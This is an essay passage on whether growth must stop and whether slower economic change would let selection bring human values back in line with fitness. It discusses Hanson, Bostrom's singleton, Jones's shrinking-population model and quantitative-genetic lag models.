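Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, instead assumes that the economy keeps its present pace, doubling every fifteen years. In a passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he calculates that ten thousand years of this would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰. Every atom in the galaxy would then have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Growth would run into difficulty long before then, since after roughly 2,800 years there would already be one present-day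 world economy for each of the solar system's 10⁵⁷ or so atoms.

Extra resources do little to prolong growth of this kind. *Ultimate population limits*, on Jason Collins's blog, calculates that if population kept growing at the then-current rate, the mass of human bodies would equal that of the Earth in about 2,500 years. Using up Mars as well would add less than ten years.

Spreading into space can't keep exponential growth going either. If settlers move outwards in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so it doubles each time its radius grows by 26%. After 10,000 years of expansion, the next doubling takes 2,600 years. After a million years it takes 260,000, about as long as Hanson thinks the forager population took to double.

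### Does a limit on atoms limit value?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that prosperity need not depend on the quantity of matter. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he imagines a universe containing one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which that person is a god. Hanson accepts that virtual worlds could become more detailed without limit, but he thinks creatures like us would gain less and less from the detail. Someone could perhaps design minds that cared enormously about refinements found only after billions of years of searching, but Hanson sees little reason to expect anyone to do so.

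Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, tried to set a generous upper bound on the size of the economy. He imagines a single second of experience worth as much as the world's annual output, then a whole year of such seconds, then every atom in the galaxy as a person living through such a year. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in 9,150 years. Karnofsky's figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it brings the date forward by only about 116 years. Even if a guess about how much value an atom can support were wrong by a factor of a million, the date would move by only about 700 years.

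Readers of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* replied that value depends on information more than on atoms. Physics seems to limit information too, through the Bekenstein bound, which caps how much a region of a given size and energy can hold. One reader calculated that information growing 2% a year from a single bit would reach the galaxy's limit in about 12,400 years.

This argument does not prove that value has a limit. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the same discussion, pointed out that the number of possible states being finite does not determine how valuable the best one is, and that some arrangement of matter might even have infinite value. A defender of the argument conceded that it was an intuition pump and not airtight, but added that people would probably reach any astronomically valuable arrangement in a sudden leap once they learned how, rather than through steady growth over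 thousands of years.

A limit on growth would not limit cultural change. People could keep replacing their religions, marriage customs and music forever, even if the atoms available to them and their incomes stayed the same. Hanson's own picture of the distant future includes music fashions that keep changing.

### What the rest of the forecast needs

| Hanson's forecast | What it needs besides a limit on growth |
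|---|---|
| Discovery nearly stops | Useful new designs become extremely rare |
| Culture fragments | People live so far apart that fashions change faster than news can travel |
| Incomes fall to near subsistence | Some groups pass on high fertility, and nobody restrains them |
| Behaviour becomes adaptive again | Mistakes cost descendants, in stable conditions, for many generations |

Distance will not fragment culture while everyone lives on Earth, since a signal at light speed could circle the planet about seven times in a second. If messages took a thousand years to arrive, no world elite could maintain a shared culture. So the fragmentation that would restore cultural variety requires either settlements around other stars or minds that run much faster than ours.

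The claim that incomes would fall to subsistence is a version of an argument Thomas Malthus made in 1798. If population grows exponentially and resources do not, people must eventually become poor enough for misery to stop the growth. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux accepts the logic but says the premises have never quite fitted any period of history. Farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better technique often arrived before they reached the limit of their land. Malthus was writing when deaths in Britain had begun to fall but births had not, and he mistook a temporary burst of growth for a permanent one.

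Devereaux adds that equally well-fed societies can have very different living standards. A family whose members each eat 3,000 calories a day is better off with a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct than in a mud hut. We can therefore infer less about daily life from an income near subsistence than we might think.

These cautions mostly concern centuries, and a million years leaves far more time for population to catch up with resources. But Hanson still has to assume that high fertility is passed on and that new ways of life do not keep cancelling it. In *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (Unenumerated, 2009), Nick Szabo suggests that culture might escape the Malthusian trap if it keeps changing faster than genes. He also gives two rebuttals: cultural habits compete with one another too, and computerised minds might reproduce and evolve as fast as any culture.

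Edgerton's cases of harmful customs in poor societies suggest that poverty alone does not make behaviour adaptive. For Hanson's argument to hold, competition must be intense enough, and last long enough, to remove such customs.

### The race to the frontier

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, works out what such competition might look like in a million years. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to almost everyone, that nothing travels faster than light, and that useful resources lie in widely separated "oases" such as stars. Colonists send out seeds, which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. A seed that lands at an empty oasis uses the resources there to build and launch more seeds. In simplified form, colonists act as if

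value of a seed = the largest possible sum, over the seeds it later gives rise to, of (chance of success × value of the new colony)

They choose how long to stay at an oasis, how many seeds to launch, and how far and how fast to send them. The calculation does not include art, leisure or looking after a used-up oasis.

Even small differences in speed matter over such distances. Suppose the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light for 500,000 years. Colonists whose methods are 1% slower will be 500 light-years behind it, and others will have taken the best oases long before they arrive. Selection at the frontier therefore favours people who spend little on luxuries. It also favours people who accept large risks, because on average only one seed from each oasis needs to succeed.

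Behind the frontier, conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, so colonists who stay put could hold theirs indefinitely. Leaving a few people behind is only a slight disadvantage in the race, and Hanson expects the ways of life of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary for a long time. On his model, then, competition could make behaviour highly adaptive at the frontier while large settled regions behind it remained sheltered from selection.

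He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. This is much weaker than the essay's forecast that most of our descendants will live near subsistence level unless someone prevents it.

### Could a government prevent it?

A reader of Overcoming Bias thought central control was likely, at least in some places, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it causes problems. Some regions might be crowded and poor, while in others people might not want to reproduce or might not be allowed to do so freely.

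Hanson thinks control would have to be global and strict. Selection favours people who can get round uneven limits, and people who are good at getting political power if power brings the right to have more children. Suppose a government holds almost everyone's numbers steady, but one person in a million belongs to a group that grows by 1% a year. That group would equal the rest of the population in about 1,400 years. A government that lasted would have plenty of time to notice, so an occasional failure need not be fatal as long as the government could still act.

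Interstellar colonisation could end a government's ability to prevent competition. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing fast, a government can send richer and better-equipped forces after colonists who break its rules. Once growth and innovation slow, it can no longer catch colonists with a long enough lead, so slower change would make competition harder to prevent.

### Bostrom's two futures

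The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest argument for central control in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so in the past. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those who evolved on the remaining planets would still look back on a record of success. And even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, later selection could remove what people value about it.

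Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, which are much the same as Hanson's ems. An upload outsources its arithmetic to a specialised module, then its language processing, and eventually its personal decisions. More efficient rivals displace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The result could be a complex, wealthy economy in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient package of abilities might be about the size of a human mind, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

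In his second scenario, workers stay conscious but lose everything they enjoy. Humour, love, games and art were adaptive for our ancestors, but if non-stop repetitive work later leads to more copies of a worker, selection will favour workers who want nothing else.

Bostrom doubts that showing off would save these pleasures, even though people dance and joke partly to display qualities that others cannot observe directly. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need to reproduce. They could also hire auditors to inspect their minds and certify their abilities. And a costly display may have no value in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

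Bostrom argues that humans are protected from such pressures for now because few people want as many descendants as possible and children take years to grow up. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so its population might double in days. No welfare programme could then guarantee everyone an income, and average income would fall until frequent copying became impossible. People with today's tastes might die out or survive as a shrinking share of the population, and he regards both outcomes as disasters.

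He examines two remedies. One is to stop the ruthless types from arising. Perfect copying would prevent random mutations, but learning and new combinations of modules could still produce unexpected motives, and some people alive today would copy themselves freely if they could. The other is to change what selection rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the activities people value. Those minds would then be the fittest. This would close the gap by changing the environment to suit people's existing values.

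Bostrom thinks private spending would probably not be enough. Rivals might take the property of those who enjoy life, by force or by influencing governments. Values might change from one generation to the next, and people who all wanted such minds to survive might each leave the expense to others. A single country could not solve the problem either, because it would fall behind countries that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could solve it, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level with no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. It might postpone wide colonisation until it could build obedience to its basic laws into the colonists. If that worked, it would answer Hanson's worry about people beyond the singleton's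 reach.

Bostrom does not claim that either scenario is likely, and he warns that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. A singleton that enforced one culture would have no rival to replace it if its norms drifted, the same weakness Hanson sees in today's world culture. Bostrom says a singleton could allow many ways of life, but it would still have to judge correctly which to favour. If a singleton lasted, growth could stop without selection bringing people's values back into line.

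### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Change might slow much sooner, simply because there are fewer people. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, models an economy in which people discover ideas as they work and everyone can use each idea. In his simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. If the population shrinks at a constant rate, income per person rises towards a ceiling:

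final income = present income × exp(g / η)

Here g is the present growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which population falls. If both are 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. In a second version, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and the ceiling is only 60% to 90% above today's income. With one set of Jones's parameter values, growth falls from 1% a year to about 0.13% after a century.

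A small population can avoid this problem if it stays the same size. Jones explained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business that if each person has one idea a year and the population is constant, ideas keep accumulating. But if the population shrinks by 1% a year, all future ideas will total only about 100 years' worth at today's rate.

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*. If the economy falls to some percentage of its peak, he argues, it will produce innovations at no more than that percentage of the peak rate. He describes this as innovation grinding to a halt, and a reader of Overcoming Bias fairly objected that it only slows in proportion. Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* gives a formula for how much innovation would remain:

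T = D × log₂(1 + H / D)

Suppose a growing economy doubles every 15 years, and world fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman. With 28-year generations and a replacement level of 2.1, the population would halve about every 58 years. If the economy shrank at the same rate, its total output over the whole decline would equal the output of about 34 more years of ordinary growth. The decline would therefore bring only as much innovation as those 34 years of growth.

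In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson says he used to expect a fast-growing, closely connected world. He now expects economic decline and a pause in innovation to begin in about 40 years and last several centuries, until insular groups such as the Amish make the population grow again. Jones also mentions that selection may favour high-fertility groups, but he sets that possibility aside to study what a shrinking population would do. The pause is far from certain. In an abstract quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones adds that the world could find talented researchers it has so far overlooked, and that AI might assist or replace human ones.

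Even if the slowdown came, people's surroundings would keep changing. Towns would empty, the average age would rise and incomes might fall, which could change who has large families and why.

### A faster economy of ems

Hanson has also described a future in which change speeds up. The economy grew much faster in each of its great eras than in the one before, and if the pattern holds, within about a century it might start to double every few weeks or months. He calls such predictions "fantastic" and admits that they rest on only a few data points. He suggests that ems would cause this speedup, and guesses that they will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale.

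Ems could find this economy calmer than ours. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed, so an economy that doubled every month would double only once in 83 years of the em's experience. To the fastest ems, running at a million times human speed, a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take at least 18 hours, so their cultures might fragment even if none of them left the planet. Ordinary humans would mostly live in retirement on their investments while the economy changed far too fast for them to follow.

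Selection would act on ems far faster than on people. An exact copy inherits its original's skills, memories and motives, so heritability starts close to one. If the copies of one excellent worker tripled every month while all other ems doubled, those copies would grow from a thousandth of the population to half of it in about 17 months. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people, nearly all of them devoted to their work, with wages barely high enough to live on.

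Bostrom fears that this kind of competition will remove friendship, play and perhaps consciousness, but Hanson thinks ems will keep recognisably human feelings. The two forecasts are compatible because Hanson is describing an era that might last only a year or two of calendar time, and he expects something stranger to follow.

Most people's values would not have come back into line with selection in either case. Human motives would hardly change in so short a time, and ems with better-adapted motives would outnumber the people who kept the old ones. Bostrom notes that artificial intelligences could also copy themselves almost instantly. If their motives had not come from human brains, selection among them could produce well-adapted values without changing any human ones.

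## Would slower change be enough to re-align values?

Slower change would give selection more time to adapt values to current conditions before those conditions changed again. Whether that would bring values back into line depends on how fast selection acts compared with how fast conditions change. Biologists have a model that compares these rates, which they mostly use to study whether animals and plants can adapt quickly enough to a warming climate.

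### Following a moving target

Great tits do best if their chicks hatch when caterpillars are most plentiful. As springs get warmer, caterpillars appear earlier, so the best date for laying eggs keeps getting earlier too. Birds that lay close to the best date raise more young, and the young inherit some of their parents' timing. The average laying date therefore follows the best date, but always lags behind it.

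Michael Lynch and Russell Lande worked out the mathematics in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch took it further in 1995. Gomulkiewicz and Houle (2009), in *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution*, give the main results. In each generation, selection closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the population's average and the best value:

gap closed per generation = (G / Vs) × gap

G is the additive genetic variance, the part of the trait's variance that parents reliably pass on. If the trait is measured in standard deviations, G equals its heritability. A larger Vs means weaker selection, so an individual loses less fitness by being a given distance from the best value.

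Now suppose the best value moves by k standard deviations every generation. At first the gap is small, selection is weak, and the population falls behind. A wider gap makes selection stronger. Eventually, as Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, the population moves as fast as its target and stays a constant distance behind it:

lag = k × Vs / G

fitness lost = 1 − exp(−lag² / 2Vs)

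When the lag is small, the loss is about lag² / (2Vs), so doubling the speed of change doubles the lag and roughly quadruples the loss.

If the best value of a hypothetical trait with a G of 0.2 and a Vs of 25 moves 0.01 standard deviations a generation, the population ends up 1.25 standard deviations behind and loses about 3% of its fitness. If the best value moves ten times as fast, the lag approaches 12.5 standard deviations and the loss approaches 96%. Even if perfectly adapted couples could raise ten children each, couples that far behind would average less than half a child, so the population would die out before the lag grew that large.

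If change then stopped, selection would close 0.8% of the remaining gap each generation. The gap would take 87 generations to fall below half its initial size, or about 2,400 years with 28-year generations.

These results depend heavily on Vs. Gomulkiewicz and Houle put the median Vs very roughly at 6.5, based on studies of selection in other species, which means stronger selection than in the example. The table keeps G at 0.2.

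| Vs | Change in best value per generation | Eventual lag | Fitness lost | Time to halve the gap once change stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.8% | 600 years |
| 25 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 3% | 2,400 years |
| 25 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 96% | The population dies out first |
| 250 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 27% | 24,000 years |
| 250 | 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.3% | 24,000 years |

The second and fourth rows show that weaker selection, unexpectedly, eventually reduces the population's fitness more, by 27% instead of 3%. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope". Under weak selection, a population has to fall far behind before selection is strong enough to make it keep pace. If wealth now protects people from the consequences of maladaptive values, those values could fall far behind in the same way, although so large a lag would take many thousands of years to build up.

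Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, looked for the fastest change that a population can survive. They simulated almost 120,000 populations, with traits and strengths of selection like those measured in the wild, and steadily shifted the trait value that selection favored. Only about 5% lasted 240,000 generations. The team concludes that most species can sustain genetic change of no more than 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation. For people, that limit is one standard deviation every 700 to 1,400 years.

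This is a limit on survival, and people are in no danger of dying out because their motives are out of date. But a species can be numerous and still lag far behind what selection favours because, as Kopp and Matuszewski point out, survival depends on absolute fitness, while adaptation depends on relative fitness.

### What a tenfold slowdown would do

In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, a post on remedies for cultural drift, Hanson considers slowing economic growth so that the economy doubles every 200 years instead of every 20. We can put this tenfold slowdown into the model, though economic growth is only a rough guide to how fast the best values change.

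Suppose the best value of some trait has moved 0.1 standard deviations in each of the ten generations since industrial growth began, or one standard deviation in all. Selection has had time to close only about 4% of that distance, so the gap is 0.96. If change now slows tenfold, the best value moves 0.01 a generation, but with a gap of 0.96, selection closes only 0.008 a generation. The gap would keep widening, very slowly, towards 1.25. Change would have to slow about thirteenfold for the gap to start shrinking.

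The same slowdown would work better with the stronger selection in the first row of the table. The gap would shrink from 0.87 towards 0.33, with half the improvement coming in the first six centuries.

Slower change reduces only k. If change became ten times slower but selection also became ten times weaker, the lag would stay the same, as the second and last rows show. If everyone had the same value of the trait, G would be zero and the gap would never close. Hanson's account of culture has the same structure, with variety in place of G, but it adds internal change, which slower growth would not necessarily stop.

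### Where values do not fit the model

Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, set out the assumptions behind these equations. Fitness depends on one trait and follows a bell curve that peaks at a single best value. Many genes each add a little to the trait, and individuals mate at random. These assumptions may be reasonable for laying dates but often fail for human values.

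There is no obvious point beyond which a stronger wish for children would lead to fewer descendants. In the Swedish records, the number of descendants rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, even in the largest families. Selection would then stay strong as the gap closed. In the invented population of 100 women, family size could rise by about 0.14 standard deviations in one generation, compared with 0.008 in the example above, where the gap was one standard deviation. The wait of 2,400 years is therefore probably much too long for this trait, provided that new ways of life don't cancel the gain. It may be much too short for a love of music, because nobody knows whether loving music affects how many descendants someone has.

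Shared norms violate another assumption, that there is a single best value for selection to approach. A family's best policy on dowries, for example, depends on what other families do, so a society in which everyone pays dowries and one in which nobody does could both be stable. Slower change might then just give people more time to settle into the custom they already have.

Traits can also share genes, so selection on one trait can shift another. Suppose the genes that make people more cautious also make them less sociable. If the best level of caution keeps rising, selection for caution will push sociability below its own best level and hold it there. Kopp and Matuszewski call this the "flying-kite effect", because the population is pulled along at an angle to its target's path. Slower change would reduce this maladaptation, and if change stopped completely, selection would be able to remove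 it.

The biggest departure from the model is that people learn. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) extends the model to include plasticity, the direct effect of the environment on an individual's traits, without any genetic change. Let B be how far the best trait value moves when the environment changes by one unit, and b how far individuals adjust by themselves. Selection has to make up only the difference, B − b. If people learn nine-tenths of the adjustment they need, the lag in the example falls from 12.5 to 1.25, as if change were ten times slower.

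Pagel and colleagues cite estimates that great tits could cope with warming of almost 0.5°C a year if they adjust their laying dates in this way, but only 0.028°C a year if they rely on genetic change. They are wary of the higher figure because it assumes that plasticity has no drawbacks and works equally well in extreme conditions.

Learning can also move values away from what is adaptive. Suppose greater wealth makes larger families more adaptive, because parents can feed more children, but people respond to wealth by having fewer. Then b is negative, and learning widens the gap that selection has to close. If growth stopped, this response would stop increasing. But people would still be just as rich, and they might go on having small families for the same reasons.

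### Ten thousand years of farming

The history of farming is the closest we have to a test of slower change. People in some regions have farmed for about ten thousand years, and for most of that time their way of life changed slowly by modern standards. If slow change is enough to re-align values, farmers' motives should have come to suit farming.

Hanson thinks they mostly did not. He argues this in blog posts from 2010 and 2017, which Arjun Panickssery has collected in *Our Past*. One post summarises what Hanson had read about foragers and farmers. In his account, foragers travel more, work fewer hours, are relaxed about sex, and like to share things and settle disputes by discussion. Farmers stay near home, work long hours at tedious jobs, are more polite and more faithful to their spouses, accept rank, and believe in gods who punish wrongdoing. The two descriptions also sound like modern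 liberals and conservatives.

Hanson's explanation, which he also gives in *The Age of Em*, is that religion and social pressure made farmers live in ways that felt unnatural, and that wealth has since weakened the influence of both. In the posts, he adds that the pressure worked because poor farmers were never far from death. He says ten thousand years is long enough for some genetic adaptation but "much less than full adaptation".

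Hanson's claim requires selection on forager motives to have been weak. Ten thousand years is about 357 generations. In the model, with a G of 0.2 and a Vs of 25, selection over that time would have closed 94% of a gap that opened when farming began, leaving few forager motives to return to. If selection was ten times weaker, with a Vs of 250, about three-quarters of the gap would remain.

His own account suggests why it might have been. Religion and social pressure could have shielded forager temperaments from selection, just as a custom against sugar would shield a strong sweet tooth. A farmer who ploughed, obeyed and stayed married like everyone else would have raised as many children as they did, whatever he felt privately.

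The evidence for the thesis is mixed. Ancient DNA shows that selection changed digestion and immunity during the farming era, but the results on behaviour are hard to interpret, so they don't show whether farmers' temperaments changed. Hanson relies partly on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. In it, people in rich and poor countries differ roughly as he says foragers and farmers did. But people in rich countries also have more schooling and are more likely to live in cities, and either could change their attitudes without a return to older motives.

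Hanson also relies on psychology, quoting a passage that cites more than 175 published experiments on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their culture's norms. This evidence now looks weaker than it did in 2010. Many Labs 4, a project run jointly by many laboratories, could not reproduce one of the classic findings. Hanson also mentions a 2008 study in which people who startled more easily held more conservative views, but later researchers with larger samples failed to reproduce that result. Even if this account of how fear works is wrong, religion and social pressure could still have made farmers conform.

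Some facts fit Hanson's thesis badly. He lists having fewer children among the forager traits, but forager women typically bore four or more, so a country that averages 1.5 has not gone back to forager family sizes. Some foragers were also not easygoing and equal. The Kwakiutl, who lived mainly by fishing and gathering, had hereditary nobles and slaves. Hanson makes an exception for ranking at school and work, which he says industry needs. That may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, since any attitude that moves away from forager ways can be counted as a need of industry.

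Hanson finds an earlier example in Rome. As wealth grew, the strict patriarchy of the fifth century BC gave way to a society that enjoyed the arts and gave women more freedom. If wealth had this effect in an ancient farming society, fast industrial change isn't needed to explain a shift toward forager values. But in the same centuries the Romans also enslaved huge numbers of people, which was not typical of foragers.

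Hanson's 2017 version of the thesis relies less on vestiges of the past. He proposes that people settle matters by open discussion and enforce shared ideals together when life is safe and plentiful, but rely on strength, personal allies and demands for loyalty when they feel threatened. Individuals differ in how safe they have to feel before they switch. If this is right, the modern change in attitudes did not require selection, and poverty or war could reverse it within a few years. The pace of change would matter much less than how rich and safe people felt.

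This evidence makes it plausible that farming norms depended on pressure and weakened when the pressure eased. The stronger claim, that people are returning to a specifically forager way of life, is much less secure. Even the weaker claim counts against slower change as a remedy, because it suggests that thousands of years of slow change can align what people do without changing what they want, and that the alignment lasts only as long as something enforces it.

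### Does a long enough time erase old motives?

Ten thousand years may be too short a test. Hanson has argued that over much longer periods, a species comes to reflect the environment it ends up in more than the one it started in. He was talking about aliens, in a debate over whether people should send messages into space, and said that beings a million or a billion years more advanced than us would have had ample time to adapt.

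The anthropologist Jerome Barkow disagreed in Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won't Go Away*, arguing that species change through selection, not just the passage of time. He gave the example of sharks, which have been around for 450 million years because their design works. He thinks basic human psychology has hardly changed even as people took up very different ways of life, since a child adopted from one culture into another grows up as a full member of the new one. He also sees the same basic emotions in chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours five to seven million years ago.

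Barkow is right that time alone is not enough, but his examples do not show that a mismatch would last. Sharks kept their basic design because it kept working, so they had no mismatch to correct. Adopted children show that human populations have similar minds and learn well, but they can't show whether all those minds have changed in the same way since the Stone Age.

For three-quarters of a gap to survive a million years (about 35,700 generations in the model), selection would have to be about a thousand times weaker than in the example with a Vs of 25. So Hanson's prediction holds if people with the old motives leave even slightly fewer descendants in each generation, while Barkow's holds only if the difference is close to zero.

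Evolved values might do no harm if, as Barkow says, an advanced species can adapt its environment to itself. He expects people to use genetic technology to make their children healthier and better-looking, but doubts that they would want to change their basic motives, because their descendants would be strangers to them.

People could make their existing motives adaptive by changing the environment so that acting on those motives led to more descendants. But an environment that satisfies a motive does not necessarily make it adaptive. Cheap sugar and reliable contraception are standard examples of mismatch, even though both give people what they want.

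### Years or generations?

The same yearly change is larger per generation in a species with longer generations. Chevin and colleagues measure environmental change per year, then multiply by generation time, the average age of parents when their children are born. If the best value of a trait moves one standard deviation in a thousand years, it moves 0.002 standard deviations per generation for great tits, whose generation time is about two years, and 0.028 for people. Other things being equal, people would lag 14 times as far behind the best value.

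Having children later has the same effect on genetic selection as faster change. If the average age of parents rises from 25 to 32, each generation has to cope with 28% more change, and the lag eventually grows by the same percentage.

Cultural selection can take anywhere from about a year for songs to centuries for norms that spread only when one society replaces another. A slowdown could therefore give people plenty of time to adjust their tools but still leave far too little time for selection between societies.

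Hanson questions whether clock time matters. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of AI. He argues that their case for expecting AIs to develop alien values would apply to any descendants who change through selection or training. Some people answered that AIs might change faster than other descendants. Hanson replied that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the rate at which the creatures experience events.

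It is reasonable to care about how much people experience in a given period, but selection acts over generations. A century contains fewer than four human generations, however eventful it feels to the people living through it. It would contain thousands of generations of minds that could copy themselves within days.

### What slowing would cost

After a century, an economy that doubles every 20 years is 32 times as large, while one that doubles every 200 years is 1.4 times as large. Slowing growth that much would probably delay cures for diseases and keep many people in poor countries poor for much longer. These harms would begin at once, while any improvement in how well people's motives suit their surroundings would take centuries.

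Hanson thinks that slower growth would probably also bring wages down to subsistence level. An economy that doubles every 200 years grows by 0.35% a year. If its population grew by 1% a year, income per person would halve in about a century. Fertility is now too low in most countries for this to happen soon, but it could happen if high-fertility groups became a large part of the population. Slower change might therefore eventually make selection stronger too, by removing the wealth that makes modern life comfortable.

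A slowdown would also be hard to sustain. A country that kept innovating while others held back would become richer and better armed, so the others would have a strong reason to follow it.

Slower change keeps evidence about values useful for longer, an advantage that the moving-optimum model leaves out. Someone who wants to know how a marriage custom affects the number of grandchildren has to wait about 60 years. At the present pace, the economy doubles three times while they wait, and the answer may no longer apply. If the economy doubled every 200 years, it would grow by less than a quarter during those 60 years.

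### Other remedies

Hanson's list contains seven alternatives to slower change, each of which acts on one of his other three quantities.

| Option | What it would change | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bring back poverty, famine and disease | Selection pressure | Enormous suffering and loss of life |
| Bring back frequent war | Selection pressure | Death and destruction |
| Let markets decide marriage, child-rearing and law | Selection pressure | Firms pursue profit, not descendants |
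| Let AIs or ems compete for subsistence wages | Selection pressure | Adapts the values of machines, not of people |
| Split the world into dozens of insular cultures | Variety | Less innovation, and hard to enforce |
| Treat cultural activists as villains | Internal change | Blocks useful reforms as well as harmful ones |
| Restore the norms of successful cultures from before 1700 | Internal change | Those norms suited a different world |

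He asked people in online polls how desirable, helpful, achievable and likely each option was. Respondents rated the market option and the split into insular cultures highest overall, and competition from AIs lowest. They also liked the last two options in the table but thought them nearly impossible. The polls show what people who follow Hanson's work find attractive, but they are not evidence about what would succeed.

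**Harsher competition** would be the most direct way to strengthen selection, but it might strengthen the wrong kind. If a third of children died before adulthood, as in many past societies, more than 40 million of those born each year would die. Selection would act mostly on resistance to infection and hunger, and only weakly on what people value. Rapid selection involves many deaths in the wild too. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought that killed 85% of the birds in a population of Darwin's finches while average beak size changed by 0.66 standard deviations. Overcoming Bias acknowledges that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm, and adds that even drastic measures might not restore enough selection pressure.

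Markets would be a milder form of competition. They have improved technology quickly because customers notice when a product fails. But a company can prosper by selling entertainment that leaves people less time for their families. Letting firms compete over marriage and child-rearing would favour adaptive norms only if someone earned more when customers had more descendants.

Insular communities can form and grow without anyone agreeing on a plan for the whole world. Groups such as the Amish already add cultural variety, and those with many children who stay will grow. The burden falls largely on the members, especially children who would prefer another life and must give up their family and friends to get it. If such groups replaced the present world culture, they would also innovate much less, at least for a time. A reader of Overcoming Bias hoped that a religious revival could spread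 a more adaptive culture without the long wait for these groups to grow. Conversion is certainly faster, but converts may choose a religion for reasons unrelated to how many descendants its members leave.

People could also found new communities to try out different norms. The kibbutzim were trials of this kind, although their founders were not trying to raise fitness. Many of them had children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents. Parents increasingly wanted their children at home, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had nearly disappeared. Within a few generations it was clear that many parents disliked the arrangement, but it is much harder to find out how it affected their descendants.

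Measuring even family size would take a large trial. If family sizes varied as much as in the invented population of 100 women, researchers would need about 480 women under each set of norms to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 children per woman. In practice they would need many separate communities, because women in one town share schools, jobs and house prices. People who volunteer to live under unusual norms also differ from those who don't, so a norm that worked for them might fail for others.

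Hanson's most ambitious proposal is futarchy, a form of government he invented. Voters choose a measure of success, and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. Suppose the measure is the size of the population in a hundred years, and the government is considering a payment to parents. One market predicts the population with the payment, and another predicts it without the payment. If the first prediction is higher, the payment becomes law. Hanson suggests choosing a goal that rules out the collapse of civilisation and treating that goal as sacred, so that people would be proud to make sacrifices for it.

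Futarchy, which uses betting markets to choose policies, would not require waiting for selection, and it would give people who understand the effects of norms a reason to reveal what they know. But traders would have to bet on results that most of them would not live to see, with almost no past cases to learn from. The predictions could also mislead. If governments usually introduce payments to parents when the economy is doing well, traders may expect a larger population after a payment because of the strong economy rather than the payment. Hanson says futarchy is only now in small trials, 25 years after he proposed it.

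Choosing the goal is also difficult, because voters would choose it using the values they already have. If those values are maladaptive, voters may prefer a goal that requires little of them. Even a well-chosen goal would work only while people kept treating it as sacred, and that commitment would itself be a shared norm that could drift like any other.

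## Should anyone want values that selection favours?

Closing the gap is worth its cost only if people have some reason to want values that raise fitness. Counting grandchildren cannot supply that reason, because behaviour can be adaptive or maladaptive, and good or bad, in any combination:

| | Usually raises fitness | Usually lowers fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Most people think it good | Looking after one's own children | Giving up a family to nurse strangers |
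| Most people think it bad | Taking a weaker neighbour's land | Addiction to a dangerous drug |

An argument that values should move back towards what selection favours therefore needs an extra premise about what people want or ought to want, and Hanson supplies one.

### Lineages that disappear

In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines someone who does not mind being maladaptive as long as they achieve their other goals. His reply is that "maladaptive lineages go away". In steps:

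1. A person wants something to happen in the distant future.
2. It will happen only if the person's successors bring it about.
3. Lineages with maladaptive values disappear.
4. So the person has a reason to want their lineage to have adaptive values.

The argument is about what an aim requires of a person who already has it, not about whether selection is good or whether anyone has a duty to have children. The lineage could be a family, but it could also be a religion or a school of thought, since pupils can carry on a teacher's work.

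The Shakers, a celibate American sect, are a lineage that nearly disappeared. They depended on converts and adopted children, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If any Shakers hoped that later Shakers would remake society, that did not happen. But furniture makers who never joined the sect still copy its designs, so step 2 does not hold for every aim.

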